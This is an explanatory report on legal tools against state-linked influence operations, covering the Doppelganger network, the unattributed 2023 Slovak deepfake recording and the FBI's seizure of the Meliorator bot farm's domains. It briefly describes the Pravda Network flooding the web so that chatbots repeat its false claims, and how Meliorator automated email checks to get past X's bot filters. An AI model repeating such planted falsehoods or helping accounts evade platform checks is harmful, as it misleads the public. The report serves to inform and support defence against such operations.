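# Legal action against state-linked influence operations that use AI

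## What these operations are and which legal tools apply

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion in another country while hiding who is behind it. It is state-linked when evidence shows that a government runs it, pays for it or directs it. European officials often call such operations foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The best-documented recent cases are Russian, but Russia is not the only state involved. At the end of 2024 the US Treasury, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, announced sanctions on an organisation under Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a Moscow affiliate of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

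Governments have published the names of many people who do this work. The largest group comes from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations company that Western governments accuse of running much of the Doppelganger network of cloned news sites. Britain has sanctioned three senior figures and 63 other SDA employees since October 2024, 49 of them on one day in May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026). The EU listed 24 SDA employees that November. Britain had already listed 22 of them, according to Martin's *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026).

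As early as February 2018, American prosecutors brought criminal charges against 13 Russians and three companies over the 2016 presidential election, according to *13 Russians Indicted as Mueller Reveals Effort to Aid Trump Campaign* (Apuzzo and LaFraniere, 2018).

Yet almost none of the people named in such cases has appeared in court over them. *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, a guide by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, profiles eight important figures. Seven are under sanctions. The eighth, Mira Terada, served time in an American prison, but for laundering drug money. A good part of the reason is that most operators live in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest them. The other reasons are that most of the legal tools work without a trial and that little of what a propagandist does is a crime.

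### Who takes part

Court papers and leaked files show a division of labour among the official who orders an operation, the contractor who runs it, the technician who builds it and the local helper who makes its messages sound native.

In the Doppelganger case the official is Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to the Russian president. According to The Insider's (2026) summary, the EU's sanctions decision states that major SDA operations abroad need his approval and that another Kremlin official, Sofia Zakharova, oversees part of the daily work. An FBI agent reached a similar conclusion in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), a sworn statement giving a judge the grounds for a warrant. The agent drew on the notes of SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, who recorded at least 20 meetings at the presidential administration between April 2022 and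 April 2023. The notes refer to "SVK", and the agent inferred from the context and other records that these initials meant Kiriyenko.

Sometimes an intelligence officer gives the orders. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes the hacked messages of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia. In May 2022 a GRU officer sent Dougan links to two stories about supposedly sinister American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia and asked him to post them on his Telegram channel, which he did at once.

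Using a contractor makes the state's link to the content less direct. SDA, for example, is a commercial company with government clients. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) examined leaked data on Storm-1516, a network that spreads false videos and articles, often in the name of real news outlets. According to that data, the GRU officer who wrote to Dougan worked under cover as a deputy director of a think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which also financed Dougan's work, so in this case the funder was hard to distinguish from the intelligence service.

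Much of the contractor's staff does ordinary office work. The 49 SDA employees Britain listed in May 2026 include writers, translators and video makers, according to the UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*. The EU's list includes caricaturists, media monitors and a system administrator.

Technicians register web addresses, rent servers and write the software. They often have to buy what they need from foreign companies, which leaves payment records and customer accounts that investigators can use. Britain has also targeted suppliers. In November 2025 it sanctioned AEZA Group, which provided internet hosting for SDA's campaigns against Ukraine.

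Local helpers are the hardest group to judge. Cristo (2026) reports in *Revealed*, based on hacked data, that RRN, a news site in the Doppelganger campaign, approached hundreds of Russia-friendly commentators. According to The Insider, internal SDA documents helped establish links in Israel between participants in a campaign and local journalists, influencers, rabbis and members of parliament. Such links do not prove that a helper knew who was behind the request or broke the law. But helpers, unlike the officials and contractors, usually live where Western police can reach them.

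### What AI does and what people still do

The clearest official account of AI in such an operation is the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, which describes the Meliorator bot farm. A bot farm is software that creates and runs many fake social media accounts at once, each posting as a persona, or invented person. Russian operators used AI to create Meliorator's profiles, many of which purported to belong to Americans. Bot farm software can also include text and image generators, so that one operator can supply posts for many accounts.

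Influence operations also use AI in advertising and fake news articles. The FBI agent in the Doppelganger case found that the network bought social media ads about American politicians and used AI to generate the ads' content. DFRLab reports in *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* (2024) that some of the fake personas and sites used generative AI to produce material at scale.

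A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The US Treasury has accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise of directing and subsidising the creation of deepfakes. Cloned voices are a type of deepfake. The best-known suspected example in a European campaign is the anonymous recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election.

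Influence operations also use AI in less visible ways. According to *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation based on hacked correspondence, SDA's strategists used AI to identify the most sensitive issues in each country. Operations can also target AI systems. The Pravda Network, a group of 280 pro-Kremlin sites, published about 6.3 million articles in 2025, by NewsGuard's count. That year, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated prominent false claims from the network 33% of the time.

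People still choose the targets, get the plans approved, find the money and recruit the helpers. They also place the stories, which can matter more than producing them. In late 2023 the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and an English-language site that Dougan had founded both ran a false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. Within weeks JD Vance, then a US senator, complained on a podcast about Ukrainian ministers and their yachts. Lyndell reports that SDA gathered the reposts, and the attempts to debunk the story, in a folder meant for the presidential administration. Other work takes place in the street. The same folder held reports on Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in November 2023. Lyndell writes that Russian agents painted them.

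AI therefore makes content and fake identities cheaper to produce, but the operations still have a chain of command and still make purchases. Investigators follow both. The legal tools below can be used whether a person or a model wrote the text.

### The legal tools

Governments have five main tools. They differ chiefly in how much officials must prove, and to whom.

| Tool | Who decides | Standard of proof | Must the target be present? | What the target loses |
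|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | A government, usually on advice from its intelligence agencies | None in law; analysts state how confident they are | No | Anonymity |
| Domain seizure (US) | A judge, on an investigator's affidavit | Probable cause | No | Control of the web address |
| Sanctions | US: usually the Treasury; UK: a minister; EU: the member states, in the Council | US: reason to believe; UK: reasonable grounds to suspect; EU: a sufficiently solid factual basis, if the target goes to court | No | Use of assets in the listing country, dealings with its people and companies, and usually entry to it |
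| Indictment (US) | A grand jury, on the prosecutors' evidence | Probable cause | No | Safe travel to countries that might make an arrest |
| Criminal trial | A jury or a judge | Beyond reasonable doubt | In US federal courts, yes, at least at the start; some European courts can try an absent defendant | Liberty or money, after a conviction |

Attribution means establishing which people, organisation or state is responsible for an operation. A government can publish its finding without a court's agreement. Britain's statement that the presidential administration "almost certainly" tasked some SDA campaigns is an intelligence judgement. British analysts reserve that phrase for a likelihood of about 95% or more. Readers outside government can seldom check the evidence behind such judgements.

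In a domain seizure, a court orders that control of a web address be transferred to the government. The company that administers or sells the address makes the transfer, so the owner does not need to cooperate. To get the order, the government must show probable cause, which roughly means a fair probability, based on sworn facts, that a crime took place and that the property is connected to it. The judge hears only the government's side. In the Doppelganger affidavit, the FBI agent wrote that the document was meant to show probable cause and did not include everything the agent knew.

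Designation means putting a person or organisation on a sanctions list. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the lists. The British test is lower than probable cause. A May 2026 notice from the Cayman Islands' financial regulator (CIMA, 2026) reproduces the standard wording, which says the minister considers that there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" the person's involvement. An official can meet that test for a translator or a cartoonist even when a prosecutor might have very little evidence to show a jury, which helps to explain how the sanctions lists grew so long.

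The consequences of a sanctions listing vary. EU measures combine an asset freeze with a travel ban, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). In its *Sanctions Notice* (2026), Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) set out wider measures against one woman listed that July, including a ban on serving as a company director and restrictions on internet services.

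An indictment is a formal criminal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in private and normally hears only from the prosecution. It is not a finding of guilt. Trial is the only stage at which the defence can test the evidence before the people who decide the case, and at which prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A government that cannot bring the accused to court can still use every tool in the table except the last, and can use them together. DFRLab recounts that in September 2024 the United States seized 32 domains, charged two employees of Russian state media and put ten people and two entities under sanctions.

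### Why the lie itself is seldom the crime

Democracies are reluctant to punish political falsehood, and the United States is more reluctant than most. The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the leading opinion rejected the idea that falsity alone puts speech outside constitutional protection. A foreigner writing from Moscow cannot claim that protection, but American readers have their own rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

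American prosecutors therefore build their cases on what operators do in order to speak. Payments are the most useful ground. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president impose sanctions in response to a foreign threat, and makes wilful violation a crime. The argument in the Doppelganger affidavit then runs as follows:

1. OFAC designates a person or company, and from then on nobody in the United States may supply goods or services for their benefit without a licence.
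2. Someone abroad, acting for the designated person, leases a web address from an American company. The company unwittingly supplies a forbidden service.
3. The money for the lease enters the United States from abroad in order to promote that violation, which meets the definition of international money laundering.
4. The web address is property involved in the laundering, and the government may seize it.

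This argument does not depend on whether the articles at the address are true. The method fails where no designated person is behind the purchase or where the operators buy nothing from American companies.

Trademark law fills part of the gap. A cybersquatted domain is a web address registered to look like another organisation's, such as washingtonpost.pm. If the site displays the newspaper's registered logo in a way likely to confuse readers, the people running it may be guilty of trafficking in counterfeit goods or services. The offence depends on copying the mark, so it does not cover a propaganda site with its own brand. The FBI agent therefore used this ground only as a secondary one, and only for some of the domains.

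The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or a party, to register with the Justice Department. Someone who registers and labels the material properly may lawfully publish much the same message, so the crime is concealing the client. Even when prosecutors can reach a defendant, the case can concern related conduct rather than the propaganda itself. Eckel reports in *Russian Woman Who Lied About FSB Ties Is Sentenced to 14 Months* that an American court imprisoned a woman for lying about her contacts with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

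There are exceptions, mostly in Europe. Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, which can cover a misrepresentation made for a foreign power with the aim of interfering in British politics. Prosecutors must still prove the foreign connection, and that the accused either intended to interfere or was reckless about doing so. Sanctions come closer to punishing speech itself. The Council of the EU's *Russian hybrid threats* announced sanctions on several Russian television presenters, largely for what they broadcast about the war in Ukraine and President Putin. British internet sanctions go further by requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep a sanctioned person's content away from users in Britain. Ministers can impose those restrictions on reasonable suspicion, without first proving a crime in court.

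## Tracing the maker of the Slovak election recording

A government cannot sanction or charge people it cannot identify, so most of its legal tools depend on first establishing who was responsible. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to discuss buying votes. Fact-checkers and officials called it a fake the same day, but more than three years later, nobody has publicly established who made it.

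### The levels of attribution

To hold a state responsible for a deepfake, investigators have to establish four things, and each calls for different evidence.

1. The content is fake. The people in it can deny it, listeners can point to unnatural speech, and analysts can look for the source material or for traces of editing.
2. These accounts spread it first. Timestamps, forwarding labels and platform records give the order in which accounts posted, but only for the accounts an investigator can see.
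3. This person made it. Proof usually has to come from the maker's side: draft files on a computer, an account with a voice-cloning service, a payment, a message to an accomplice or a confession.
4. This state ordered it. Investigators need a link between the maker and officials, such as instructions, money, intercepted conversations or internal documents like those that settled the question for Doppelganger.

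The person who posted a fake may have made it, received it from the maker or found it in a chat group. Even if investigators identify the maker, that person may have produced a fake that suits Moscow without any contact with Moscow. An intelligence service that reads a government's messages may learn who ordered an operation before it knows which employee produced a given clip, but investigators without such access have to start from the content.

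Doubt about a deepfake's origin can delay even a public warning. *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*, by Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas, cites a senior US official who said that the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security can speak out faster if they know a foreign actor is behind the deepfake. If its maker might be American, officials hesitate because they fear seeming to influence the election or restrict speech.

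### Why AFP and Slovak officials judged it fake

The clip lasts two minutes and 13 seconds. It shows still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the daily *Denník N*, with subtitles for two voices that resemble theirs. The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, reconstructed the case with the German newspaper *taz* and published a translated transcript. The voice like Šimečka's talks about votes from "the settlements", meaning poor Roma communities. The voice like Tódová's asks whether she is going to win a raffle, apparently a way to disguise a bribe.

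Slovak law bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, and the clip appeared during that period. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the ban kept the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the recording. The police warning on Facebook that afternoon mentioned only fake videos and recordings in general. However, *Denník N* posted a short notice at 3:58 p.m. that the video was a hoax, and a longer one that night with a statement from the Interior Ministry.

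The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that Šimečka called the clip a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense". Tódová also denied it, saying "It's my words, but not my sentences" in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). Denials from people accused of a crime are weak evidence on their own, so the finding that the clip was fake depended on others who examined the audio.

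AFP, a French news agency, checks facts in Slovakia for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its fact-checker Robert Barca started checking the clip at 3:45 p.m. and published his verdict shortly before 10 p.m. Barca said in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio, so he consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of war), and marked the passages where the intonation and melody were unnatural.

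The Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats used similar signs to assess the recording. Daniel Milo, its director at the time, told The Dial that his staff had judged it artificial from the way both people spoke and their unnatural tempo. The Council for Media Services, a state regulator, independently reached the same conclusion.

Everyone who examined the clip relied largely on careful listening, which is weaker than a forensic test and will work less well as cloned voices improve. It was enough in this case because the defects were audible, both supposed speakers denied the conversation, and nobody appears to have produced evidence that it took place.

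Nobody could say how the maker had produced the recording. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz, told Kőváry Sólymos that somebody might either have recorded the dialogue and used AI to replace the voices, or have trained a model on the two voices and generated the speech from it. The difference matters to investigators because the first method would mean that at least one person had performed the lines and could be a witness or a suspect.

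Other cloned voices circulated in the same campaign, and accounts of the election often confuse the recordings. The best known was a clip in which Šimečka seemed to announce a plan to raise the price of beer. It surfaced a few days before the vote-buying recording. The far-right party Republika posted it, according to Levine and Savoia (2023), in *Slovakia’s election deepfakes show how AI could be a danger*. The post does not prove that Republika produced the audio, but it gave journalists and police an organisation to question, which they lacked for the vote-buying recording.

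### From Telegram to Facebook

The first public trace of the video is a post on the messaging service Telegram at 12:05 p.m. on 28 September. It appeared on the channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Telegram labelled the post as forwarded from an account called "Gabika Ha". Kőváry Sólymos counted more than 13,000 views and almost 500 shares.

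Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, brought the recording a much larger audience when he posted the video on both of his personal Facebook accounts at about 3 p.m. He wrote that he had "no doubt" the recording was real and that the police would soon be coming for Tódová, according to The Dial, which quotes his post. His posts got about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Barca put the total on Facebook at more than 100,000 views and counted another 30,000 from a single post on Instagram. People also shared the clip on TikTok and by chain email, sometimes with a transcript.

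Marček was the recording's most successful distributor, but no evidence shows that he made it. When Kőváry Sólymos asked him where he had got the video, he named no source and said that he received about 300 messages and emails and posted what he liked. He had shared false material before, including a video of supposed American soldiers in Bratislava who were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace. It is therefore plausible that he simply posted what reached him, though somebody could have chosen him as an outlet.

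These figures are minimums because CrowdTangle, the Meta tool that researchers then used to follow posts, did not cover ordinary personal profiles, where most of the sharing took place. It covered Facebook pages, public groups and verified profiles, where only 20 posts concerned the fake. Milo, who also had no access to closed groups, estimated that hundreds of thousands of people saw posts containing the audio.

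The Council for Media Services asked the platforms to block the clip or label it as fake. TikTok acted first, and Meta had started to block posts by late evening. Milo told Devine and colleagues that TikTok and YouTube deleted copies, while Facebook deleted some, labelled some as false and left the rest alone. Marček's posts stayed up with a label. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) adds that Meta did not answer one request to remove the clip, and that Meta's rules on manipulated media covered only video deepfakes at the time. Telegram left the video up.

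AFP published its verdict nearly ten hours after Harabin's post. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, complained to the International Press Institute that a clip blocked on one platform continued to circulate on the next. Labeling or deleting a post also doesn't identify who made the recording. If a platform deletes a post without keeping the account records, it may destroy evidence that police would need.

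### Looking for the maker

The video can be traced back only as far as Gabika Ha, a hidden personal Telegram account. Outsiders cannot see where such an account got a file. "We can't identify patient zero," Šlerka told Kőváry Sólymos. The Interior Ministry's centre reconstructed the spread separately and also found no earlier appearance on Telegram. The video may have circulated earlier in private groups, which neither Šlerka nor the centre could search.

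Harabin's channel had forwarded the account's posts 27 times before, beginning in July 2021. On 9 September 2023 the account had supplied a series of photographs of Harabin meeting supporters at a festival, and Kőváry Sólymos inferred from them that whoever ran the account had spent the day with him. The username resembles the name of Harabin's wife. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing anything of the kind, and hung up when asked whether the account was hers. His spokesman later told *taz* that posting the video had been a "private decision". Nobody has shown publicly who ran the account, which no longer exists.

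Even a firm answer would show only who passed the file to Harabin. That person could have received it from someone else without knowing it was fake.

Telegram preserves some metadata, the technical details stored with a file. The video's metadata did not identify its author, but it gave a creation time of 10:04 a.m. on 28 September, two hours before Harabin's post. That time applies only to the finished video, and somebody could have generated the audio days earlier.

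Journalists could go no further because they could not compel anyone to answer. Police could have asked Telegram for the account's registration data, questioned Harabin and Marček as witnesses and sought a warrant to search their devices. Slovak authorities do not appear to have said whether they took any of these steps. Such inquiries can succeed. American investigators found the man behind a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, and prosecutors put him on trial.

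Journalists have had more success investigating Slovak hoaxes that had an open promoter. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported that in one hoax before the country's 2024 presidential election, almost half of the shares and comments on the main promoter's video came from profiles that behaved like fake accounts. The researchers had a named person and a visible set of accounts to analyse. The 2023 recording, however, passed first through a hidden account and then through the profiles of people who may well have been real and sincere.

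### The suspected Russian link

Suspicion of Russia rests mainly on the recording's timing and theme. On the day it appeared, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) published a statement in which its director, Sergei Naryshkin, accused the United States of using blackmail, bribery and other means to secure victory for Progressive Slovakia. The statement named Šimečka. The following evening, the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast an interview with Harabin, who suggested that the election might be rigged. The recording's two main distributors had long supported Russian positions, and Marček had visited occupied Crimea in 2018 while a member of parliament.

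Milo found this persuasive. He told Devine and colleagues that in his professional view the deepfake was part of a wider Russian campaign to interfere in the election. He had left the ministry by then, so this was an expert's opinion and not a finding by the Slovak government. While still in office he had been more guarded, telling *Denník N* that the recording and the SVR statement had similar features but that "we cannot prove a connection". In *The Dial* he called Russian involvement a hypothesis and said, "If I were a Russian operative, that's how I would have done it." Jānis Sarts, who directs a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications in Latvia, saw the same parallels but told Devine and colleagues that no known evidence showed the recording came from Russia.

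The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Published accounts disagree on the order of events. The Dial puts the SVR statement two hours after Harabin's post, whereas Sarts puts it just over an hour before the recording surfaced. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried the statement at 11:43 a.m. Moscow time (10:43 in Bratislava), which supports Sarts's account. But the metadata date the video file to 10:04, about 40 minutes before the RIA report.

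If both times are right, whoever assembled the file did not get the idea from RIA. They might have had advance notice of the statement, which would point to coordination. They might have read it on the SVR's website, if the service published it early enough. Or they might have chosen the same theme independently.

That last possibility is serious, because fear of election fraud was already widespread in Slovakia, and a Slovak who wanted to hurt Šimečka could have chosen the theme without any suggestion from Moscow. A survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory found that up to 54% of voters feared election fraud. Republika and Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, both raised possible manipulation of the vote in their campaigns.

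Harabin's television appearance adds little, since nobody mentions the recording in the International Press Institute's transcript of the broadcast. He argued that the statistics office had a contract with ESET, a Slovak computer security company, and that ESET cooperated with the CIA. The company has rejected that old accusation.

The Slovak foreign ministry accused Russia of unacceptable interference and summoned its ambassador. The Russian embassy denied the accusation. The ministry was protesting the SVR statement, which the SVR had published under its own name. No official had a comparable basis for protesting the recording.

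Some descriptions of the case go further than the evidence. Kőváry Sólymos called the clip a "pro-Kremlin" hoax, which fairly describes whom it served. The International Press Institute presented the events as a clear demonstration of how Russia conducts its information war, even though its own reconstruction traces the recording no further back than Gabika Ha. The public evidence shows that the recording is a deepfake that served Russian interests and that pro-Russian politicians spread it. Nobody has published evidence, such as an instruction, a payment or a document, that links it to a state.

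### The criminal complaint

Tódová filed a criminal complaint with the help of Safe.Journalism.SK, a platform that supports journalists under attack. International Press Institute's *Slovakia* gives the grounds as suspected defamation and criminal damage to the rights of others. Police could therefore have solved the case by identifying the maker, whatever that person's motive and with or without a foreign connection. Tódová also wanted police to act against a former right-wing member of parliament who had forwarded the clip. She told The Times she doubted that they had the means or the will to trace the clip.

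According to the International Press Institute's timeline, a prosecutor refused to investigate on 9 January 2024. Tódová said the reason given was that there was no recognisable criminal offence. Yet Women Press Freedom reported in an update dated 6 March that a prosecutor was investigating and that Tódová had testified that day. Prosecutors may have reversed the refusal or opened a new proceeding. Neither organisation explains the change or mentions a suspect.

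Slovak prosecutors and police do not appear to have announced a charge since, or said that they closed the case. The inquiry may have stalled for lack of a suspect. Slovak investigators can suspend proceedings for that reason, as they did in April 2025 in a separate case over the leak of Fico's medical records. TASR's *Investigation into Leak of Fico's Medical Records Halted* (2025) quotes a prosecutor's spokesman, who explained that the investigator could not establish facts justifying the prosecution of a specific person. The authorities have not publicly confirmed a suspension in the case of the recording.

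Fico returned as prime minister after the election and, according to the International Press Institute, removed Milo. In July 2025 the police announced that they were examining possible British interference before the same election. TASR's *Police Investigate Possible UK Interference in 2023 Slovak Elections* (2025) connects this to Fico's claim that Britain's Foreign Office had paid influencers, through a media agency, to sway voters towards Progressive Slovakia. The government was therefore pursuing a suspicion of foreign help for the party that the recording had attacked, although this does not show that anybody dropped the case of the recording.

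### Whether the recording decided the election

Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with just under 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia several points ahead, and some commentators took the reversal as a sign that the deepfake had swung the result. The Dial wrote above Ondřej Kundra's article that a digitally altered video "swung" the election, but Kundra wrote in the text that nobody can definitively gauge its influence.

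The exit polls are poor evidence for the claim. Pollsters interview people after they have voted, so a voter whom the recording had persuaded to choose Smer would normally have reported voting for Smer, and the poll would already have included the effect. The gap between poll and result needs another explanation. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, points to distrustful Fico supporters who were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Tomáš Valášek, then vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave The Times the same explanation.

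De Nadal and Jančárik call it "reductive" to describe the election as the first swung by deepfakes. They list conditions that favoured Fico well before the recording existed. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Almost four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. The war had brought high energy costs and many refugees, and 69% thought that the refugees received preferential treatment. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active since at least 2010. These conditions make a Smer victory easy to explain without the recording, but they do not measure what it added, and De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim that it added nothing. They argue that researchers may underestimate such material when it moves through private messages or when politicians spread it.

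There is little direct evidence of how the recording affected voters. Valášek said that his party's own analysis showed it doing better than before among undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. That is more credible coming from a losing party, which has some reason to blame a fake, but the party could not compare the result with an election in which nobody heard the recording. Šimečka told Devine and colleagues that nobody could know whether the recording had changed the outcome, and that it "probably had some effect".

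Another theory is that the recording brought out people who already disliked Progressive Slovakia. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK suggested this to The Times soon after the vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper written in early 2024, develops the argument and concludes that the fake recording played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters. However, it describes its analysis as speculative and hypothetical because of a lack of data. A Polish study of the campaign, *Wybrane przykłady dezinformacji* (2024), assumes that disinformation played a key role, so it is not evidence for that claim.

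Slovaks cast about 3 million votes, so the five-point gap between Smer and Progressive Slovakia was about 150,000 votes. The recording could have created that gap through persuasion alone if it had moved about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. Through turnout alone, it would have had to bring out about 150,000 extra Smer voters. AFP counted about 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, many of them presumably repeat views or views by people who had already made up their minds. Closed groups and emails would raise the total, perhaps to the hundreds of thousands that Milo estimated. Even then, the recording would have had to influence an extraordinary share of its audience to account for the whole gap. A smaller effect is entirely possible, particularly as about 30% of voters were still undecided a week before the clip appeared.

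Smer finished first but needed coalition partners to govern, and a week after the vote The Times was still reporting that Fico might lose the negotiations.

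## Seizing the domains behind the Meliorator bot farm

In Slovakia, investigators could not trace the source past a hidden Telegram account. The FBI had more leads on Meliorator because its operators had opened 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) through two domains bought from an American company.

On 27 June 2024 a federal court in Arizona issued warrants to seize the two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. The US Department of Justice announced the operation on 9 July and unsealed two FBI affidavits, one for the seizure and one for a search of the accounts. The same day the FBI published a technical advisory with the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, Canada's cyber security centre, and the Dutch police and intelligence services. According to the advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), people affiliated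 with RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today, used the software to spread disinformation to and about the United States, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel.

### What the software did

Operators controlled Meliorator through a panel called Brigadir, Russian for "foreman". One tab held "souls", the invented identities behind the accounts, and another held "thoughts", the actions the accounts could carry out. Behind the panel, a program called Taras built the identities, registered them on X and ran the actions. A database stored the finished identities.

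An operator made a soul by picking an archetype and setting whichever details mattered. The software filled in the rest, including the persona's location, politics and biography. It also grouped personas with similar views. The operator then chose a thought, which was an action such as liking, reposting or commenting on somebody's post, and applied it to one soul or many. Other thoughts were for routine upkeep, such as logging in to existing accounts.

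Some accounts had a photograph, a biography and stated political views, and these did most of the posting. Others were almost blank and mainly liked what somebody else had shared. The most convincing ones drew on data compiled by a web crawler associated with a site called Nemezida, or on similar collections. These accounts gathered followers and repeated false stories from both bots and real users.

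American officials called Meliorator "AI-enhanced", a description that fits the profiles better than the posts. The FBI found that the developers had used AI to generate profile photographs, and it named a free tool, Faker, as the source of photographs and biographical details. Faker is not an AI model; programmers ordinarily use it to fill test databases with random names and addresses. Meliorator could also tailor a message's topic and framing to a persona's archetype, but the advisory does not identify a language model that wrote the messages. According to the FBI, the accounts built from the Nemezida data had no AI component.

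The posts that officials made public needed little AI either. A supposed Minneapolis resident named Ricardo Abbott posted a video in which President Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the forces that had liberated them from the Nazis. Another account, posing as a voter, replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. A third claimed that fewer foreigners were fighting for Ukraine than public estimates suggested. Most of this was genuine footage of Putin, and the deception was about who was sharing it.

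The developers tried to make the accounts hard to spot. The software disguised the operators' locations, handled X's email checks automatically, and had each bot follow popular accounts that suited its stated interests. It could answer private messages but generally avoided them, since a real conversation requires quick replies. The code also contained references to Facebook and Instagram, which the FBI took as a sign that the developers meant to expand beyond X.

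None of this guaranteed an audience. The account that posted the "gifts" video had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which gives the fullest press account of the search affidavit. According to the advisory, most of the accounts that the bots followed had more than 100,000 followers. Courthouse News' *Feds launch crackdown on Russian social media bots* mistakenly reported that the propaganda accounts themselves had that many.

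### Why two domains mattered

Meliorator needed a working email address for every account it registered on X. The domains supplied them as follows:

1. The operators bought a domain. Whoever controls a domain can create as many email addresses ending in its name as they like.
2. They connected the domain to a mail server. The FBI's records show mlrtr.com using an outside mail service from 21 April 2022 and a server under its own name from 3 June.
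3. Meliorator used addresses on that server to register accounts on X.
4. X sent a confirmation code to each address. The code arrived on the operators' own server, where the software read it and returned it to X.
5. The account became active, and the software could answer later requests for a code in the same way.

Of the 968 accounts, 922 used email addresses at mlrtr.com and 46 used addresses at otanmail.com, according to VOA's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X*. Registering a .com domain usually costs less than $20 a year, and using their own domains spared the operators from opening hundreds of mailboxes with an ordinary email provider and passing its checks. But the supposedly unrelated accounts then shared two email domains, so once the FBI knew the domains, it could ask X for every account registered with them.

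The warrants ordered Namecheap, which had sold the domains, to redirect both to FBI-controlled servers, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*. A warrant that the Justice Department (2024) obtained that October, for two unrelated domains, shows how Namecheap does this. Every domain has name servers, which tell other computers where to find its website and deliver its mail. Namecheap replaces the owner's name servers with the FBI's, so the FBI can decide where the traffic goes without anyone having to enter or even locate the owner's computers.

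An FBI official predicted in the affidavit that the seizure would have a significant effect. The operators would no longer receive the codes they needed to get past X's bot filters, and they could not open new accounts with addresses at the two domains. They also lost the web address where the developers had hosted Meliorator. However, they kept the server and the code, and the loss of an email address did not remove an account that was already active.

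### How the FBI traced the buyer

The investigation began with a tip from another US government agency, which the affidavit does not name. According to the court documents, an RT deputy editor-in-chief, whom the FBI calls Individual A, proposed the bot farm to the network's leaders in early 2022. The leaders, who wanted ways to distribute material beyond television, approved the plan. That April, the lead developer (Individual B) and others began buying infrastructure while hiding their names and location.

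According to the documents, an FSB officer set up a "private intelligence organization" in early 2023 with the approval and financial support of the Russian presidential administration. Its members included Individual A and other RT employees. The FBI alleges that its real purpose was to advance the work of the FSB and the Russian government, partly by spreading disinformation through the bots. The affidavits describe Individual A and the FSB officer as two people with different employers, although Courthouse News reported them as one person.

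Agents tested the tip by tracing the accounts. X gave them the email addresses behind suspect profiles, many of which used domains the agents did not recognise. The sales records for mlrtr.com led to a buyer who supposedly lived in Lithuania and had connected through a Lithuanian virtual private network, which hides a user's real location. But he had also opened his email without that protection, which showed that he was in Moscow.

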